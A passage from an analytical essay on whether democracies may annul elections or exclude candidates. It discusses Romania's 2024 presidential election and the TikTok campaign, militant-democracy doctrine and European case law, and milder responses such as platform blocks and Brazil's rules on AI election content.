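The answer is very different for second place, where Lasconi beat Ciolacu by 2,742 votes. If the campaign took at least 2,743 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it decided who would face Georgescu. That is about one vote for every 1,800 people in an audience of 5 million, too small an effect for any survey to detect. Nobody knows the direction of the effect either. Lasconi also drew on protest voters, so the campaign may well have cost her more votes than it cost Ciolacu, in which case her lead would have been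 larger without it. In a race that close, almost any campaign could have changed the result, including a legal one.

### Does a jump from 3% to 23% prove manipulation?

The Romanian Presidential Administration's poll-based argument does not rely on these estimates. It attributes everything in the result above the earlier 3% to the campaign.

The pre-election polls are too low a starting point for measuring Georgescu's gain. They gave him between 4.5% and 10.5%, according to Pieńkowski, and the last one in the intelligence papers had him at 10.6% three or four days before the vote. The pollsters also left out Romanians abroad, who cast 821,000 votes, about 40% of them for Georgescu, according to Pop-Eleches. Without those votes, his result falls to roughly 21%, which is still about ten points above the last poll.

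Exit polls help show how much of that gap was polling error. They question people who have just voted, so their errors cannot come from voters who changed their minds later. According to EDMO, an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, they put Georgescu at 16%, missing about a quarter of his support at home. Perhaps his voters were less willing to talk to pollsters, or pollsters looked in the wrong places. If the last pre-election poll missed the same share, his real support at that point was about 14%. He would then have gained seven points in a few days, or roughly 600,000 votes, which is more than the margin he needed. The correction is a guess, but it suggests that polling error explains a good part of the jump and probably not all of it.

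Several hundred thousand voters seem to have shifted late in the campaign. TikTok is an obvious possible cause, and so is ordinary protest voting. *Romania: Political Developments and Data in 2024* (Stan and Zaharia 2026) records that anti-system, Eurosceptic and sovereigntist parties together won more than a third of the vote in the 2024 parliamentary elections. Georgescu and George Simion together won 36.8% in the first round of the presidential election. Most of Georgescu's voters may therefore have already wanted a radical candidate. The Romanian outlet PressOne argued that Simion had softened his positions to win over moderates, and that disappointed supporters turned to Georgescu, whom they already knew. The Constitutional Court had also kept another nationalist, Diana Șoșoacă, off the ballot, so her supporters had to choose someone else.

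Pop-Eleches surveyed 2,100 Romanians in the week before the vote. He found that Georgescu's supporters trusted parliament and the parties much less than other voters and were less satisfied with the economy and with democracy. Lasconi, the other surprise of the first round, had no alleged TikTok operation behind her, but her supporters were also more dissatisfied than average, though less so than Georgescu's. Pop-Eleches also lists late events that could have helped Georgescu, including support from Orthodox priests and pictures of ballots marked for him, which made him look like the protest candidate with a real chance. Even the electoral bureau's order to remove his unmarked campaign material may have won him votes, because it was almost impossible to enforce and let him present himself as a victim of the "deep state".

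A jump in support is strong evidence of manipulation only if honest campaigns rarely produce one, but unknown candidates do sometimes surge late, particularly when established parties are unpopular. Even if TikTok caused the whole rise, that would not show that the illegal part of the campaign did, because some of the videos came from real supporters who posted voluntarily. The effect that matters for an annulment is the difference between the actual result and the result the same campaign would have produced with labelled advertising, declared spending and no fake accounts in the comments.

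That difference could be small. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary from Nature Asia, and it persuaded many of them anyway. The difference could also be large, if viewers would have scrolled past a video marked as a paid advertisement, or if TikTok's system would never have recommended it without the fake comments. Researchers could test the effect of labels by showing the influencers' videos to two randomly chosen groups, with the labels that Romanian law required for one group and without them for the other. This would measure the effect of omitting the labels, which the polls and vote totals cannot do, though it would not show how Romanians voted in 2024.

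## When may a democracy exclude candidates or parties to protect itself?

When a candidate is excluded before the vote, judges don't have to estimate how many votes a campaign moved, which is the hardest question about annulment. Instead they have to predict what a person or party would do with power. European law on exclusion grew out of militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of people who would use them to abolish it. Lawyers developed the doctrine for parties that were openly hostile to democracy, long before fake online accounts existed.

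### What Loewenstein learned from Weimar

Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had emigrated to the United States, set out the doctrine of militant democracy in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (Loewenstein, 1937). He argued that the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, had "foundered on its own concepts of constitutional legality". The Nazis used free speech, parliamentary seats and the immunity that came with them to attack the republic, while also building a private army. The republic banned political uniforms for less than two months in 1932. By then, any constitutional amendment against the radicals needed their own votes to pass.

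Loewenstein thought fascism was a technique for gaining power disguised as an ideology. He admitted that suppressing ideas tends to fail. Germany had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats came back. But he believed a state could disable a technique piece by piece. *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (Loewenstein, 1937) sorts the laws that European democracies had passed into 14 groups, including bans on subversive parties, private militias and political uniforms. He was least hopeful about foreign influence. Money seemed to flow from fascist states to movements abroad through private individuals, and he doubted any government could stop it.

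Loewenstein accepted that this defence could go as far as "violating fundamental principles", and called the result "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy. Some of his examples now look like warnings. He praised Estonia, where the president had ruled since 1934 with almost unlimited powers and a single party. In Austria, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss outlawed extremists of all kinds in May 1933, then crushed the Socialists nine months later, although they were loyal to the constitution. Loewenstein condemned this, but most of the party laws he described also let governments decide who was subversive, and only some countries allowed an appeal to a court. In Czechoslovakia, followers of the banned Nazi parties regrouped under Konrad Henlein, whose party became the second-largest in parliament.

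Excessive tolerance is also a doubtful explanation for Weimar's fall. The president appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, when the Nazis had no majority. A month later, after a fire at the parliament building, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties, and the government used it to jail Communist deputies. A firm ban on the Nazi party might have prevented this. But conservative politicians could also have refused to let Hitler into government, and an emergency power already in the constitution helped him keep power.

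### The German test

West Germany's 1949 constitution turned the doctrine into a legal procedure. The Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party that, through its aims or its adherents' behaviour, seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", meaning human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. By 2017, applicants had sought a ban five times and succeeded twice, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *12 Thesen zum NPD-Urteil*.

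The first ban, in 1952, was on the Socialist Reich Party, whose leaders were former Nazis and which had won 11% in the state of Lower Saxony the year before. The judges relied largely on how closely its people, programme and organisation resembled those of the Nazi party. The second, in 1956, was on the Communist Party, which had won 2.2% in the last federal election. The judges looked for an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards the constitutional order and found it in the party's doctrine and conduct. They held that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future.

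In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court abandoned its earlier position and required "specific and weighty indications" that a party could achieve its aims before it could be banned, a condition the judges called potentiality. They found that the National Democratic Party (NPD) was working systematically towards an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans only, but refused to ban it, according to the court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017). The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and no other party was willing to govern with it. Outside one tiny village that it dominated, it had not intimidated people on a scale that threatened free debate.

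Potentiality is a lower bar than imminence, because the state doesn't have to show that a takeover is near. The judges also declined to weigh the harm of a ban against its benefit, because they reasoned that the constitution already lists every condition for one. Their safeguards limit which evidence counts against a party. Statements by its leaders count, but acts by ordinary members or outside supporters count only if they reflect a basic tendency in the party or the party has expressly adopted them.

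The state must also keep its own agents out of the party's leadership. An earlier case against the NPD, begun in 2001, failed mainly because intelligence informants held senior positions in the party, according to Theil's *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (2017). In the second case, the applicant had to prove that it had deactivated its informants in the leadership before announcing the application. A government seeking a ban must therefore give up its best inside sources at about the time it most needs evidence.

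The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) calls a party ban the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one". The court left it to parliament to create lighter sanctions by amending the constitution, which parliament did that year. In 2024 the court cut off state funding to the NPD's successor for six years.

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) would easily meet the potentiality requirement, since it came second in the February 2025 federal election with 20.8% of the vote. A case against it would depend on its aims and on which statements can be attributed to the party. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence service classified the whole party as confirmed right-wing extremist, mainly because of its ethnic understanding of who belongs to the German people. The service suspended the classification within days, while a Cologne administrative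 court considered the party's challenge.

That label is not a ban and would not bind the constitutional judges. Only the federal government or either chamber of parliament can apply for a ban, and none had done so by the end of 2025, although the Social Democrats had voted in June to prepare for an application. The AfD shows a difficulty with the 2017 test. The judges won't ban a weak party, but banning one that is strong enough to meet the test takes away the choice of millions of voters, more than ten million in the AfD's case.

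### The tests in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights reviews party bans mainly under the freedom of association. A ban must meet a "pressing social need". *Das NPD-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 17. Januar 2017*, a Bundestag research note, describes this requirement as a high hurdle similar to the German one.

In *United Communist Party of Turkey and Others v. Turkey* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Turkey had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by dissolving the party before it had begun any activity. Turkey's constitutional court had relied on the word "communist" in the party's name and on passages about the Kurds in its programme. The European court accepted that a programme can hide a party's real intentions, but held that a state must compare the programme with the party's actions to show this. That was impossible here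 because the party had not yet acted.

In *Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the Turkish constitutional court's 1998 dissolution of Refah, an Islamist party that had led a coalition government. The European court asked whether there was plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy, whether the leaders' and members' words and acts could be attributed to the party, and whether those words and acts together gave a clear picture of an undemocratic model of society. It found that Refah's leaders had advocated separate legal systems for different religions and the introduction of sharia, and had left open the use of force.

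The European Court of Human Rights found the threat imminent because of Refah's strength. The party was already in government, and a poll in January 1997 had put it at 38%. The court held that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its plans. But the case was weakened by the fact that Refah had not introduced any of these plans during its year in office, and much of the evidence consisted of speeches from before then. Some of its politicians later founded the AKP, which has governed Turkey since 2002, so the dissolution did little to keep the movement from power.

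*Ždanoka v. Latvia* (2006) concerned a ban on individual candidates. Latvian law barred anyone from standing for parliament who had stayed active in the country's Communist Party after it tried to overthrow the newly independent government in January 1991, as Tatjana Ždanoka had. By 13 votes to four, the judges found no violation. The state had to prove her active membership after that date, but not that she was dangerous at the time of the election. The judges accepted this because of Latvia's recent history, and told the Latvian parliament to keep the ban under constant review and end it soon.

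Lithuania's constitutional court found that President Rolandas Paksas had broken his oath of office by granting citizenship to a businessman who had financed his campaign. He was impeached, removed from office and barred from ever standing for parliament again. In *Paksas v. Lithuania* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights did not question his removal but found the permanent and irreversible ban disproportionate.

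### Romania's new conditions for candidates

Diana Șoșoacă, a member of the European Parliament who led the far-right party S.O.S. România, registered for the presidential election of November 2024. Two voters complained on 4 October. The next day the Constitutional Court removed her from the race by five votes to two, with two judges absent, according to the rights group APADOR-CH in *Cum ar putea fi modificată Constituția ca să-i convină și Curții Constituționale*.

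In *Hotărârea nr.2 din 5 octombrie 2024* (2024), or Ruling 2/2024, the majority of the Constitutional Court of Romania reasoned from the president's oath to respect the constitution and defend democracy. They thought it would be absurd to let somebody run who could only swear this insincerely, so they made both promises conditions for registering as a candidate. They held that Șoșoacă's public statements were consistently antidemocratic and antisemitic, and that she rejected Romania's membership of the EU and NATO, which they regarded as guarantees of its democracy.

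The judges relied on evidence of conduct the complainants had described, such as speeches, interviews with Russian media and receptions at the Russian embassy, and treated it as common knowledge. They required no conviction by another court. They also did not ask whether Șoșoacă could win or what she could do if she did, so the ruling has no test like the potentiality or imminence requirements in the NPD and Refah cases.

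Judge Laura-Iuliana Scântei argued in dissent that the constitution and the election law list the conditions for candidates exhaustively, and that the majority had in effect legislated two more. A court can check a candidate's age or signatures from documents, but judging opinions and behaviour requires a defence and a chance to contest the evidence. Romanian law gives a party those safeguards when the judges consider banning it. Șoșoacă had none of them, because the procedure for candidates does not even require the judges to notify the person concerned. The prosecutor had also asked the judges to reject the complaints.

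Marcel Ciolacu, then prime minister and a candidate himself, said the decision seemed "at first sight" disproportionate (Meilă, *Constitutional Court's main role is to defend candidates*, 2024). Radu Cornea, a supporter of militant democracy, defends the annulment and welcomes extra protection for the presidency in *Romanian Militant Democracy in Action* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), but finds the new conditions too vague for candidates to foresee how they would apply. Cornea warns that a sycophantic court could use them to keep out democratic opponents.

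The EU and NATO ground is the hardest to defend. Militant democracy protects the rules by which citizens can change their government, and a country can leave either organisation and still hold free elections. The judges accepted that citizens may criticise the constitution and campaign to revise it, but ruled out any revision that would make the country less democratic. Cornea concludes that even a constitutional amendment can no longer take Romania out of the EU or NATO. Schupmann, in *Otto Kirchheimer and Militant Democracy*, identifies three features of militant democracy: unamendable rules, restrictions on political rights, and a constitutional court with final authority. On Cornea's reading, the Romanian judges used all three in a single day's ruling to protect a foreign policy.

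Georgescu's exclusion rested on different grounds. He applied on 7 March 2025 to stand in the rerun. Two days later the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his application, with ten of its 14 members voting for rejection (I.Ghe., *2025 presidential elections*, 2025). The Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the decision on 11 March. Some polls had him as the favourite, and he could have won in the first round, according to *Tensions Build in Romania after Leading Candidate Blocked from Presidential Election Re-Run* (2025), an analysis by the Polish institute PISM.

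The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.7 din 11 martie 2025* (2025), or Ruling 7/2025, summarises the bureau's reasons. The bureau argued that democracy depends on fair elections, so Georgescu had broken the duty to defend democracy by disregarding electoral procedures. It also wrote that the 2024 election had been annulled because of his conduct, and inferred that the judges had already implicitly found him ineligible. It considered his other documents, including his supporters' signatures, irrelevant.

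Georgescu and nine other people challenged the refusal. Their best argument was that the annulment ruling did not name Georgescu or make any finding about his conduct. They also pointed out that breaches of campaign finance law carry only administrative penalties, that an exclusion with no end date could last for life, and that Ruling 2/2024 had reserved the new conditions for the Constitutional Court itself.

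On the question of powers, the judges cited the annulment ruling, which had told the new bureau to assess candidacies by reference to "constitutional principles and values". They read this as permission to apply the constitution directly, for this election only, which is a lot to infer from one phrase. According to Marinescu (2025), in *CCR*, they accepted that neither earlier ruling had explicitly barred Georgescu, but held that both set principles for judging a candidate.

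The Constitutional Court of Romania (2025) added, in a statement by its president, that annulment concerns the whole electoral process, while registration concerns whether one person meets the conditions. The distinction is sound, but it makes the bureau's decision look worse. If the December ruling judged a process, the bureau could not take a verdict on a person from it. The bureau had to establish for itself what Georgescu had done or known, but its reasons, as the judges summarised them, rest on the two rulings and include no new evidence about him. The procedure was slightly fairer than in December because the judges had his written arguments this time.

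Two points support the bureau. First, Georgescu himself declared zero spending, whoever paid for the videos. Second, he had become a national figure partly through a campaign that the judges had found unlawful, and running again would have let him keep that benefit. The second point is too broad, though, because it would apply equally to a candidate who had known nothing about the payments.

### Aims, means and other people's acts

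The German judges considered both the NPD's aims and its strength, while the Romanian judges in Șoșoacă's case considered only her aims. Georgescu was clearly strong enough to win and may well have had anti-democratic aims, but the bureau excluded him for how the campaign was run. It is unclear whether a doctrine that courts built around aims can justify exclusion on that ground.

Loewenstein might have accepted excluding a candidate over campaign methods, since he wanted to stop a political technique. But he thought fascism needed "the spotlight of the utmost publicity", with uniforms, marches and open propaganda, and he criticised governments for watching only for secret plots. A covert influencer campaign is instead designed so that viewers don't notice it. It also doesn't reveal its sponsor's goals, since a moderate party can buy the same videos.

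Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a party may campaign to change the law or the constitution if its means are legal and democratic and the change is itself compatible with democracy. Breaking either condition can count against it. Spain's party law is based on conduct alone. Its constitutional court denied that Spain was a militant democracy, and upheld the ban on the Basque party Batasuna because of its support for the armed group ETA rather than its goal of independence. The European Court accepted that ban in 2009.

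Brazil offers a closer parallel to a manipulated campaign. In June 2023 its top electoral court barred former president Jair Bolsonaro from office until 2030 for abusing his power and state media by attacking the voting system, without evidence, in front of foreign ambassadors. The judges voted five to two after a trial in which he had lawyers. They punished a particular act, for a fixed time, under a law that already prescribed the penalty. Romania's bureau could rely on none of these things. A rule against dishonest means can justify an exclusion, but the exclusion then works like any other penalty, so the state has to prove who did what.

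Moldova also excluded parties for the means they allegedly used. Two days before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, its electoral commission excluded Heart of Moldova, a pro-Russian party led by Irina Vlah. The day before, a court had restricted the party's activities for 12 months at the justice ministry's request, after searches led to allegations of vote-buying, illegal funding and money laundering. The party belonged to a larger opposition bloc, which had to remove the party's candidates from its list. The commission also excluded Greater Moldova, on suspicion that it had used undeclared and foreign money and was a front for Ilan Șor, a fugitive businessman whose own party the constitutional court had banned in 2023.

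These allegations concern specific acts, so they are easier to test than a claim that somebody is hostile to democracy. Successor parties are also a real problem, as Loewenstein's Czechoslovak example shows. But allegations based on searches are not convictions, and a party excluded on a Friday cannot clear its name before a vote on Sunday. The governing party won 55 of the 101 seats, only four more than it needed for a majority. Nobody can say whether the exclusions affected the result, so the losers have a grievance that later court rulings cannot fully settle.

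Whether a candidate should answer for manipulation by others depends on the consequence. Under anti-doping rules, an athlete who tests positive loses the result of that competition even if somebody else spiked the drink, because the race was unfair to the other runners. Suspension from future races depends on fault, so an athlete who proves complete innocence avoids it. By the same reasoning, an election can be void even if the winner did nothing wrong, but barring the winner from the next one requires some fault, such as ordering the manipulation, knowing about it and keeping quiet, or lying about the money.

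Under the German rule on attribution, outsiders' acts count against a party only if they express its political will. Without such a rule, anyone could try to get a rival excluded by buying fake accounts to praise that rival and waiting for investigators to find them. This worry is realistic, since in Romania the National Liberal Party reportedly paid for some of the videos that ended up promoting Georgescu. But if only proven knowledge counts, candidates will avoid finding out about outside support, and their friends will pay for it through middlemen. A duty to check and declare large outside support would partly solve this problem, because candidates who failed to ask would then be at fault themselves.

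### The philosophical dispute

The oldest objection to militant democracy is that it contradicts itself. In 1932 the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that a democracy that defends itself by force against the majority's will has stopped being one, and that democrats must stay loyal to their flag even when the ship is sinking. Alexander Kirshner answers this in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014). His argument runs roughly as follows:

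1. Democracy has authority because every citizen has an equal claim to take part in governing.
2. Someone who would take that claim away from others wrongs them, even with a majority behind the plan.
3. A state may restrict people to stop them from wronging others, if it restricts them no more than necessary.
4. So a democracy may restrict anti-democrats' participation, but only to protect other people's participation.

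Kirshner thinks that anti-democrats keep their claim to take part in politics. Every exclusion therefore wrongs or harms somebody, and those who order it owe the excluded a way back. Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, also defends a limited form of the doctrine. He would apply it to parties that deny some citizens their standing as free and equal members of the people, not to parties that only hold extreme views on policy. On either account, the NPD's plan to strip other ethnic groups of political rights is a proper target. Șoșoacă's antisemitism might be as well, but her wish to leave NATO is not, because it takes away nobody's vote.

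Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman reject even the limited version in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017). Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Militant democracy needs somebody to decide who counts as an enemy of democracy.
2. That decision determines who may take part in the people's self-government.
3. The people cannot make it democratically, because somebody would first have to decide who votes on it.
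4. Legal rules cannot settle it either, because judging a person's hostility to the whole order always leaves room for choice.
5. So the decision is arbitrary, and the doctrine gives an arbitrary power to whoever is in office.

The conclusion is that militant democracy increases the danger it is supposed to reduce. Dollfuss fits this argument well, and so does Ruling 2/2024, which created two conditions and applied them to a candidate on the same day.

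Defenders of exclusion can dispute the second step, because barring someone from one office does not expel that person from the people. Georgescu could still vote, speak and campaign for others. But this understates the loss, because his supporters could no longer choose the person they wanted. They also remained a political force. In the first round of the rerun, George Simion, who promised to bring Georgescu back into politics, won 41%, more than the two of them together had won in November 2024.

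The fourth step matters most. Judges apply vague standards such as "reasonable" or "negligent" every day, and few people call private law as a whole arbitrary. A decision is arbitrary when there is no published test, no evidence that the other side can contest, and no real chance that the state will lose. In the NPD case, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court condemned the party's programme as unconstitutional in spirit but still ruled against the state. Critics can reply that the same court had banned the Communists under a different test, although the text of the constitution had not changed. Both points seem partly right. Procedure cannot eliminate discretion but can greatly reduce it, and the German court did this far better in 2017 than Romania's Constitutional Court did in 2024.

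The argument about enemies is weaker against rules on conduct. A judge can decide whether a candidate hid €1 million of spending without considering the candidate's politics. But a state that can prove the hidden spending hardly needs militant democracy, since it can impose the penalty under ordinary electoral law. The doctrine adds something only where the state wants to act before it has proof or go beyond the penalty in the statute, and in those cases the critics' objection applies in full. Kirshner's conditions would still allow some such exclusions, if others' right to take part were truly in danger and the exclusion ended when the danger did. Romania's authorities did not set an end date for Georgescu's exclusion.

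## What milder measures exist, and must they be tried first?

A state that excludes a candidate or annuls a vote has to explain why nothing milder would have worked. European states may now also have to explain why they did not act sooner, because the European Court of Human Rights accepted in July 2025 that a government can owe its voters protection against foreign disinformation.

### The duty to act

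The duty comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), a case that Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith brought over Russian interference while they were members of the British parliament. The parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services had described Russia as a significant threat to British democracy and noted that the government seemed neither to have seen nor looked for evidence of successful interference. The three asked the British courts to review the prime minister's failure to order an independent investigation, but were refused permission to bring the claim.

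In Strasbourg, the applicants argued that states already had to protect elections from improper pressure at home, and that foreign pressure was no different in principle. They said a state had to investigate the threat before it could choose the right protection. When the government pointed out that nobody had shown that interference affected any election result, the applicants answered that this was because nobody had investigated. They had also listed gaps in British law. For example, no single body was responsible for stopping foreign interference, and online political advertisers did not have to reveal who was paying.

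The government replied that Russia had not stopped anyone from voting, and that people vote for such complex reasons that one false post was unlikely to change a vote. It also warned that a duty to investigate would draw state bodies into partisan disputes.

The judges accepted part of the applicants' case. The Convention requires elections to be held under conditions that ensure the free expression of the people's opinion, and the judges held that this covers the flow of information before the vote as well as the count. Hostile states could now spread disinformation faster and more widely than before. If there is a real risk that such interference will impair the very essence of voters' rights, a state may have to take protective measures and keep them under review. According to *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR*, this was the first time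 the court recognised that disinformation and foreign interference engage this right.

The judges nevertheless found unanimously that the United Kingdom had not violated it. Two parliamentary inquiries had examined the interference, and parliament had then passed three laws that, among other things, made foreign interference a crime and required online campaign material to name its promoter. The judges saw no international consensus on what a state must do. They also thought the line between fighting disinformation and censorship was very fine, so they left governments a wide choice of measures.

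This duty is weak. The judges rejected a separate obligation to investigate, although a flagrant failure to look into credible allegations could count against a state. The duty also covers only elections to the legislature, so it did not apply to Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, the main subject of the parliamentary reports, and would not apply to Romania's presidential election.

One passage in *Bradshaw* may help governments with thin evidence go too far. In *Refah*, the court had held that a state facing an established and imminent danger need not wait until a party has seized power. In *Bradshaw*, it cited *Refah* as authority that states need not wait until a threat is established and imminent, which is a much looser rule. The court also warned, however, that states may abuse measures against such threats to influence their own elections.

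András Jakab, one of the judges, agreed with the result but wanted clearer standards. He would sort state responses into those the Convention forbids, those it allows if they are proportionate, and those it requires. He suggested milder measures such as showing users whether an account belongs to a verified person or a bot, delaying posts by a few hours to slow their spread, and regulating influencer marketing. In his view, the Convention requires governments to weigh such options openly and update their rules regularly, but it does not require any particular one of these measures.

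### Six measures side by side

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France's block of TikTok in New Caledonia, 2024 | Deadly riots | Prime minister | None set; it lasted two weeks | An administrative court, mostly afterwards |
| Brazil's block of X, 2024 | X defied court orders and had no legal representative in Brazil | One Supreme Court judge | Until X complied; it lasted over five weeks | Five judges, within days |
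| Brazil's orders on campaign content | Banned or unlabelled AI content, false claims | Electoral judges | Platforms may have only hours to comply | The full electoral court |
| EU crisis mechanism | A serious threat to public security or public health | European Commission, if the board of national regulators recommends it | Three months, extendable by up to three more | EU courts |
| Canada's public warnings | Incidents that threaten a free and fair election | Five senior civil servants, by consensus | Only during the campaign | An independent assessment after each election |
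| Romania's rules for the 2025 rerun | Unmarked or illegal political content | Central Electoral Bureau | Five hours to remove a post | In practice, after removal |

### Blocking a platform

The ruling on France's block of TikTok in New Caledonia is the most detailed guide to when a European government may switch off a platform, although the block was a response to riots rather than a campaign. In May 2024 the French parliament was changing who could vote in New Caledonia, a French Pacific territory with a strong independence movement. Riots broke out on 13 May and killed several people, and the prime minister ordered the block the next day.

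French emergency law lets the interior minister shut down online services that incite or glorify terrorism, but that was not the reason for blocking TikTok. The prime minister relied instead on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine judges created during the First World War to let the executive act without a statute. Islands Business (2025), a Pacific magazine, reports that officials admitted choosing TikTok because "the profile of the rioters matched the profile of the users". It adds that the state's technical note described activity on X and Facebook on 15 and 16 May, after the prime minister's decision.

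Campaigners asked for an urgent suspension of the TikTok block in New Caledonia. According to *TikTok in New Caledonia* by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, the judge refused because the campaigners had not shown immediate and concrete harm to themselves, and because other networks and the press remained available. The block ended on 29 May 2024, and the Conseil d'État (2025) annulled it on 1 April 2025.

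The judges accepted that TikTok's algorithms had rapidly spread calls to violence and that the prime minister could interrupt the service for a time. But they set conditions for a complete block:

- Exceptional circumstances must make it indispensable.
- No less restrictive technical measure may be immediately available.
- It may last only as long as the government needs to find and introduce such a measure, for example by disabling some of the platform's functions.

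The block was disproportionate because the prime minister had set it to last until the disorder ended, without making it depend on the search for alternatives.

Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) considers the annulment a hollow victory. Parliament had set the conditions for shutting down a website in an emergency, and the judges let the executive go beyond them. The annulment also came ten months after the block had ended. Such a delay would be even more harmful in an election, because a ruling ten months after the vote could not give a candidate back the last week of the campaign.

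Nobody knows whether the TikTok block in New Caledonia worked. Officials reported a calmer situation within days, but NDTV said it was "impossible to say" how much the block had contributed, because the state had also declared an emergency. The BBC's *TikTok ban lifted as New Caledonia emergency ends* reported that many users got around the block with VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from elsewhere.

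Brazil blocked X, formerly Twitter, for disobeying court orders. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered the company to close accounts under investigation and fined it when it refused. On 30 August 2024, after X had closed its Brazilian office and missed a deadline to appoint a legal representative, he suspended the platform nationwide. A panel of five judges unanimously upheld the suspension. X then complied, paid its fines and returned on 8 October.

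By that measure the block succeeded. It would also end once X complied, which X could do at any time, and that is closer to what the French judges later required than an open-ended ban would have been. But users were without X during the first round of the local elections on 6 October, and anyone who reached it through a VPN risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000. Blocking a platform to make the company obey the law may be proportionate, but fining its users that much is very hard to defend.

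### Brazil's rules on AI content

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges disputes. According to a lawyer in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, reformers gave judges these tasks in 1932 because they thought politicians had too direct an interest in the results. As a result, an electoral judge can order a post removed within an hour or two, while an ordinary court might take a month.

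In 2024 the TSE banned fabricated content that spreads demonstrable falsehoods and could harm the balance of an election. It also banned deepfakes made to help or harm a candidate, even if the person imitated has agreed (TSE, 2026). In March 2026 the judges banned posting altered content of this kind in the 72 hours before the vote and the 24 hours after it, according to Richter's *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (2026). They also barred chatbots from recommending a vote or favouring a candidate. Where manipulation is hard to demonstrate, judges may now require whoever posted the material to prove it is authentic.

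That last rule helps victims of good forgeries, who often cannot prove that the material is fake. But it can also hurt someone who publishes a genuine secret recording and cannot reveal its source.

The TSE has been less consistent about deepfakes. In a case about AI-manipulated speech that simulated support for a candidate, its judges ruled that the manipulation was itself a violation, whether or not it could mislead anyone. In September they cleared an AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son Flávio because it had appeared at a private party event. The judges had held a closed meeting on deepfakes on 18 August, according to Richter's *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições* (2026). By then parties had begun campaigning without knowing how strictly the court would apply the ban.

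Enforcement was fast but incomplete. Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, had counted 1,423 AI-made election posts by the day before the runoff, and 54% of them lacked the required label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). The count does not measure how many voters the roughly 770 unlabelled posts misled, and some may have been obvious jokes. In Brazil's 2024 local elections, most of the AI content that spread widely was satirical and easy to identify, according to a Getulio Vargas Foundation study described in The Brazilian Report (2026).

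Campaigns had brought 804 technology-related cases about Brazil's presidential race by 21 October, about two and a half times as many as in 2022, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). Courts usually decide requests to remove posts quickly, but twelve investigations into abuse of power, which could remove a winner from office, need far more evidence. Lawyers for the campaigns expect judgments in those investigations close to the 2030 election, when the winner's term will be nearly over.

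Some orders went beyond removing posts. In mid-October a majority of the court upheld an order that Meta treat the two runoff candidates equally (Morales, *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta*, 2026). The court also barred two politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from publishing false posts until the runoff, with a penalty of $20,000 a post (Morales, *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote*, 2026). The American Convention on Human Rights, which binds Brazil, forbids prior censorship almost entirely. The ban on false posts can be read as a warning of penalties rather than censorship, but a politician who is unsure whether a claim is true will probably keep quiet.

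President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Flávio Bolsonaro on 25 October. Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would seek an annulment, according to Capoccia's *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (2026). He objected to a Supreme Court judge's decision to keep polling stations open two more hours because of transport problems, although his own campaign had also asked for an extension. Both sides had used deepfakes and AI avatars of fake analysts. It is mildly encouraging that the final dispute was about opening hours rather than AI, but nobody can tell whether the AI rules were the reason.

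### Warnings and duties for platforms

Canada created its protocol for public warnings before its 2019 election. Its panel of civil servants issued no warning in 2019 or 2021 because it found that no incident met the threshold. A public inquiry led by judge Marie-Josée Hogue later found that foreign states had interfered in both elections. She concluded that the interference had not changed which party governed but might have affected the results in a few constituencies.

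The threshold was high for a reason. If officials warn voters in the last week of a campaign that a foreign power prefers a candidate, and their evidence is weak, they may move more votes than the foreign power did. In 2025 Canadian officials found a better compromise by giving regular briefings during the campaign. They described operations that fell below the panel's threshold, including one on the Chinese platform WeChat about Mark Carney, the prime minister. Voters could then judge modest claims for themselves, without the state declaring the election in danger.

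The EU's Digital Services Act works mainly through preparation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must review their risks at least once a year. The Act's crisis mechanism lets the European Commission demand faster action, but only after the board of national regulators recommends it, and the platform chooses the specific measures. The Commission did not use this mechanism for Romania's election. It ordered TikTok to preserve data on 5 December 2024, the day before the annulment, but had not yet begun its long investigation of the company.

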